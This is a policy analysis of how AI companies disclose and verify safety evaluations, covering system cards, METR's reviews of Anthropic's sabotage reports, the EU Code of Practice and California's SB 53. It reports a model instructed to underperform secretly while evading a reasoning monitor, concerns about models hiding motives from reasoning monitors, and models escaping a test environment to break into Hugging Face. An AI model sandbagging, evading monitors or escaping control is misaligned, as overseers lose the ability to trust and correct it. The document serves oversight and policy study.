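Companies usually disclose that they evaluated their main models, but often give too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the skills the test is meant to measure.

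### Three kinds of checking

People who say they have "checked" a company's disclosure may mean quite different things, and each needs different evidence.

| What to confirm | Evidence needed | Who can do it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document exists | A dated copy and the date of the model's release | Anyone | OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it began the release |
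| It covers the promised contents | The promise, broken down into specific items | Anyone with time and some expertise | The card includes results of biological tests |
| Its claims are true | The model, the raw results, internal records or staff | Someone with access | Astra really scored 55.8% on the virology questions |

The easiest check is whether a document exists, but documents change after publication. OpenAI's log for the Astra card shows six revisions between 9 and 29 September, one of which corrected health-test results from a faulty set-up. The correction to the SecureBio score came later. Two people could quote the card accurately a month apart and still disagree. If a company edits its reports without keeping a log, even this simple check is unreliable unless somebody has saved the earlier version.

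Wang and colleagues' study of the White House signatories checked the contents of their disclosures, and the researchers' frequent disagreements show that vague promises are hard to break into separate items. Loosely worded answers are also hard to check. OpenAI told the OECD that it "typically" releases system cards for significant releases that push the frontier forward or bring new kinds of risk. Its release of GPT-4.1 without a card doesn't contradict that answer, because "typically" allows exceptions. If OpenAI had written "always", an outsider could have tested the claim in a few minutes.

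Checking whether a claim is true is much harder, especially in biology. The public version of Astra refuses to answer dangerous questions, but OpenAI ran its Critical tests mainly on a version without those refusals. The 60 know-how questions have never been published, so independent scientists can't rerun that test. OpenAI has a good reason to keep them secret, since a future model could learn the answers from the internet, which would make the test useless. Publishing them might also help people who want to cause harm.

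Companies can instead give selected outsiders access, but these outsiders' work has limits too. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It could not finish the tests in which the model acts on its own, and said its analysis lacked depth because it had little time. OpenAI published these caveats in the card.

A company can also report a score honestly and still be wrong about what the model can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor had caught nearly all of the deliberate mistakes by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra underperforming if the model tried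 to do so in secret. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, which does not show that it held back in the biological tests. But an auditor could confirm every figure in the card without ruling that out.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic let outsiders test one of its safety claims before publishing it. The claim was that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in the company's code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety framework. Nothing yet depended on the outcome, because Anthropic had decided that Opus 4 was below the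 threshold that would require such a report (Anthropic, 2025).

METR received a draft on 20 August and published its conclusions on 28 October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR saw: the full text without redactions, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below its threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities, and asked follow-up questions about the answers.

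One of METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Researchers often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning, but this method is less reliable if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that this might not be true. A reader with only the public text could not have discovered the error.

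METR agreed with the main conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to act on bad motives by something like instinct, without writing them down. In that case, finding no bad motives in its written reasoning would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the final version listed 9 and 3, mainly because Anthropic had addressed some of them.

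METR also checked what Anthropic had withheld. It found that the redactions were small, that the public text marked each one, and that they covered either commercial secrets or information that could help people misuse AI. The Seoul text lets companies decide for themselves what to withhold, but METR's review means readers don't have to take Anthropic's word that its redactions were justified.

But METR could not check everything:

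- It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These helped to show that the new model was not dramatically more capable.
- It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. It managed to interview only one before publication, and found no substantial inconsistencies.
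- It could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions, so readers have to trust METR's description of them.
- It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. METR says that Anthropic made no changes.

METR mostly examined Anthropic's evidence and did not rerun its tests. It considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on its own data, but decided with the company's researchers that it would learn little from the results. A determined company could probably have misled METR, for instance by leaving out an embarrassing internal document. The review is good evidence against careless mistakes and overconfident arguments, and weaker evidence against deliberate deception.

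Anthropic's report also covered only sabotage. METR notes that it does not aim to cover other dangers, such as helping novices produce biological weapons, so METR's agreement offers no assurance about the biological thresholds.

METR repeated the exercise in 2026 and had difficulty with timing. METR (2026) first reviewed a version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, then had to review another that Anthropic sent on 3 March, before the public text was updated. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the March version generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of another Anthropic report, was more critical. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, and METR's own research has shown that answers to similar surveys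 are hard to trust. The review applies to Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not to the more powerful Mythos Preview, so a company that releases models quickly needs reviewers regularly.

### Should every company fill in the same form?

Disclosures would be easier to compare if companies reported on a standard template. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a common list of fields in 2024. For each biological test, for example, a company could state which version of the model it used, whether the model could search the web, how many attempts it had, how refusals were scored, whose performance set the baseline, and who ran the test. The company could then give its decision and the reasons for it. These fields would have let a reader spot the difference in web access that affected Astra's SecureBio comparison.

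The index is evidence that companies disclose more when asked specific questions. When the researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, every company that had also taken part in 2023 disclosed something new. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. The researchers were academics with no power to compel answers, so governments might get more.

Critics reply that a template encourages companies to fill in boxes without telling readers much. The 2024 results also offer some support for this, because several companies gained points by clarifying that they had not used human workers to create training data. That is useful to know, but saying so took them no real effort. A company that knows which items count can satisfy them all and still not disclose a serious problem that is not on the list. Wan and colleagues also found that companies' scores depended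 heavily on the effort they put in, which is not the same as being safe.

OpenAI's plan to retire two of its High tests gives some support to the older worry that a form would lock companies into outdated tests. But that worry applies only to a form that names the tests, not to one that provides common fields for describing them.

The objection about candour is harder to answer. Companies at the 2025 meeting on ranking the OECD answers feared that scorers would penalise those that admitted gaps, and the same could happen with test results. OpenAI reported that Astra's know-how score could be as high as 90% if refusals count as correct. A rival with an identical model that reported only the 63% would appear safer in a simple table, though it had told readers less. Similarly, Anthropic published a review listing three significant problems with its reasoning, while companies that invite no reviewer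 have no such list.

Requiring every company to publish both the ordinary score and the refusal-adjusted one would help, because OpenAI would then lose nothing by disclosing the less flattering figure. A template could also include a separate field for outside review, so that leaving it blank would look worse than listing criticisms. This would work less well for problems that only the company knows about, since the company could omit them and outsiders would have no way to find out.

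METR's list of assumptions was a kind of template, and METR had used a similar one when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure would have gone uncorrected if METR had only collected the completed template. METR found the mistake because the template required a specific statement and someone with access then asked for the evidence behind it.

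## What do the newer rules of 2025 and 2026 add?

METR could question Anthropic about its evidence because Anthropic had invited it. Some rules that apply to AI companies in December 2026 do not depend on a company's invitation. The European Union has spelled out what developers of the most powerful models should tell its regulator, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover part of what companies had promised voluntarily. The White House instead brokered another voluntary agreement in September 2026.

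The European and Californian rules both combine two older ideas, the White House report on each model and the Seoul safety framework, but they differ on the five questions about disclosure.

| | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What | A safety framework and a long report on each model | A safety framework, a shorter report on each model, and summaries of risks from models used internally |
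| To whom | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | The public, and a state agency for internal use and incidents |
| When | By the time the model goes on the market, then at least every six months for the most capable models | At or before release, with a yearly review of the framework |
| What may a company withhold? | From the regulator, only what national security law protects. From the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and anything that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with an explanation |
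| Who checks? | The AI Office and, in many cases, independent evaluators | The attorney general can sue, but the law requires no auditor |

### Europe's report to a regulator

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are law, so a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the regulator some other way. The independent experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind.

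A signatory's report to the AI Office contains far more than White House commitment 6 asks for. For each relevant test, the company explains how it ran and scored the test, how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and other versions of the model. It also attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials could use this material to catch errors like the one in Astra's SecureBio comparison.

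The company must also justify its decision to go ahead by explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed and which foreseeable changes would undermine its reasoning. Suppose a company writes that its model is safe as long as the model cannot operate laboratory equipment. If it later connects the model to a robotic laboratory, it has to redo the assessment and update the report before customers get the new version.

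Signatories must estimate in their safety frameworks when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. This is close to the early warning that Belfield wanted companies to give before training, though the estimate need not concern a particular training run.

The Code sets a deadline, but if the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. That is about three weeks, roughly how long Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the Code, though, a late company must give the AI Office an interim report without delay, including its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

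Signatories also have deadlines for reporting incidents, which none of the voluntary instruments set. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counting from when they learn that their model was involved.

The public gets much less than the AI Office, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could send the AI Office a 200-page report on a new model and publish nothing, if it judged that publication would not help with either. The AI Office might disagree, but the public would not know that the company had made that judgment. A White House signatory that published nothing about a significant new model would break commitment 6.

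The Code makes disclosures much easier to compare and check, but only for the AI Office, which may not have enough staff to do it. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who led the drafting recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and changing its hiring rules. They had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

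### California turns the framework into a duty

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert records it as in force since 1 January 2026. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature credits the major developers with making published frameworks an industry practice, but finds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Wang and colleagues had found much the same about the White House signatories.

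In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and a dozen others (2026) describe the approach as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to verify it.

The law covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training. They must publish a report when they release such a model, stating basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The law calls this document a "transparency report", as the White House text does, but a system card that contains the required information also meets the requirement.

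The trigger is clearer than any in the voluntary texts. A company must report before or when it makes a new or substantially changed model available to others. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would not determine whether this rule applies, because the test is computing power. Google's "experimental" label might give a company slightly more room, since the law exempts access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. But a company would struggle to claim that exemption for a model that anyone can use for free.

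Computing power has a drawback as a test of who is covered because companies often don't disclose the figure. When a company hasn't published a report, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or was never required to publish one. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027, and in doing so it must consider whether people outside a company can verify who is covered.

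The contents are narrower than those of commitment 6. The law doesn't require a company to describe a model's limitations or its effects on bias. The assessments cover only catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

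The definition does settle whether help that older chatbots already gave counts as a risk, a question on which the company thresholds for biological weapons differed. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so help from older chatbots still counts. This is close to Google's baseline of a world without generative AI.

#### What a company can now be sued for

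A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its framework risked only damage to its reputation.

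The maximum penalty for one violation is small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just reaches $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still produce the basic report but face no penalty under this provision. The larger problem is that each company still writes its own thresholds. A company can break a promise to halt at a precise test score but can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate action", so its lawyers may prefer the vaguer wording.

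Companies can still loosen their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. The Seoul commitments set no such deadline. However, a company could relax a rule on the day it releases a model that would have broken it, and explain the change a month later.

The redaction rule is the most useful of the new provisions for ordinary readers. A company that cuts something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. None of the voluntary texts required companies to reveal that they had withheld anything. Companies can partly avoid the rule because they only have to publish summaries of their assessments, and leaving a detail out of a summary may not count as a redaction.

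SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from this internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The public will get only an annual report from the Office to the legislature on safety incidents, starting in January 2027, with the companies' names removed.

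No auditor checks any of this, so the law relies partly on employees. Those who work on serious safety risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate. Their reports could matter for the claims that are hardest to verify from outside, such as whether a company ran the tests its framework describes.

### The law missed the first large incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considered the gap a mistake.

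Losing control of a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage need not be reported. Under the EU Code, by contrast, signatories must report a serious cyberattack by one of their models to the AI Office within five days.

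OpenAI asked for a stricter law that summer. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers be required to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation without waiting for an amendment and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public, created a public nuisance and broke the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).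 The newspaper reported no claim under SB 53.

These are still allegations, but the case suggests that older, general laws may do more than the new one when a company causes harm short of a catastrophe. It also shows how little the state learned from existing disclosures, since Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

### New York, Illinois and the federal question

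Ziosi reports that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so no company has had to comply with it yet. It is one of a group of state laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Like SB 53, it resembles the Seoul framework promise but adds a state government as a recipient.

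Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring annual safety audits by outside auditors from 2028, similar to the audits of company accounts. Under SB 53, a developer can report that no outsider took part in its assessments and still comply, much as a Seoul signatory could.

How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed. Yearly audits may also lag behind developers that release several models a year. Recognised auditors are in short supply. California passed laws in October 2026 to set up a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring.

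Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The July 2026 version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline in November that would let stronger state laws survive. Democrats won both houses that month and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor. At the start of December 2026 there was no federal statute on the subject.

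### OpenAI's second framework

The new rules have already changed what companies publish. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU Code. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

The new legal document covers harmful manipulation, loss of control, and radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Preparedness Framework does not. The EU Code lists the capacity to manipulate people and to evade human oversight among the possible sources of systemic risk, so the law is probably why OpenAI brought back manipulation, which it had removed from its voluntary policy in 2025. But the Preparedness Framework tracks AI that improves itself, which is not among the risk areas OpenAI named when it announced the legal document.

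Keeping two frameworks also affects what the state can enforce. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If OpenAI's framework for that purpose is the Governance Framework, a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may fall outside the penalty. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for the law and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which it revises more freely.

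A separate legal document makes sense because it lets a company stay ambitious in its voluntary promises. If all of these promises became enforceable, companies would make fewer of them. But readers now have to work out which of a company's promises are binding.

### Have the White House commitments expired?

The July 2023 signatories intended their commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Nobody defined the phrase, and a company that wanted to stop publishing part of its model reports could now try to rely on it.

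A company could reasonably argue that the newer rules have replaced its White House commitments. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, so they were meant to give way to law. SB 53 and the EU Code cover dangerous capabilities, security for model files, reports at release and information for governments, which are the core of commitments 1, 2, 3 and 6. The commitments last until regulations cover "substantially" the same issues, so the match does not have to be exact, and the clause does not specify which government has to act. A company like OpenAI, with its headquarters in California and customers in Europe, is subject to both sets of rules.

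The argument against is stronger. SB 53 doesn't cover marking AI-generated images, paying outsiders who find flaws, or research into bias. It also leaves out the limitations and effects on society that commitment 6 covers. The EU Code is broader because signatories consider discrimination and privacy when they identify risks, but the public may see none of the results, whereas commitment 6 promised public reporting. The 2023 document also refers to future bipartisan legislation, which suggests an act of Congress.

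The rules also do not cover some of the signatories. Adobe and Palantir signed the White House commitments, but a company that has never trained a model above California's threshold has no obligations under SB 53. No regulation has replaced the White House commitments for such a company.

The clause seems to apply separately to each part of the promise. OpenAI could say that the law now governs its reporting on catastrophic risk, but it would still owe the public a report on each significant model's limitations and biases. This would matter most for models below the computing threshold, because the old promise may be the only one that applies to them.

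### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) set out four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

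The reports go to the board committee. The quoted text contains no promise to publish anything or tell the government, and no deadline for an audit. It has no clause about withholding information because no publication is promised. The Accord does promise an auditor, while the 2023 commitments were weak on checking but promised reports to the public.

The auditor could still be a gain, because no earlier White House text required an independent assessment of whether a company's safeguards work, and most of the developers' frameworks do not provide for regular outside audits. But the company chooses the auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which might in time make their tests easier to compare. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns,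 because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The administration's other voluntary scheme, the review of new models before release, does send information to the government. On 9 September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the scheme's confidential rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

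Suppose an auditor finds that a signatory's monitoring failed for a month. Under the Accord, the board committee would learn of the failure and make sure it was fixed, but the company would not have to tell anyone else. If SB 53 also covers the company, it could not keep claiming publicly that it had followed its framework throughout.
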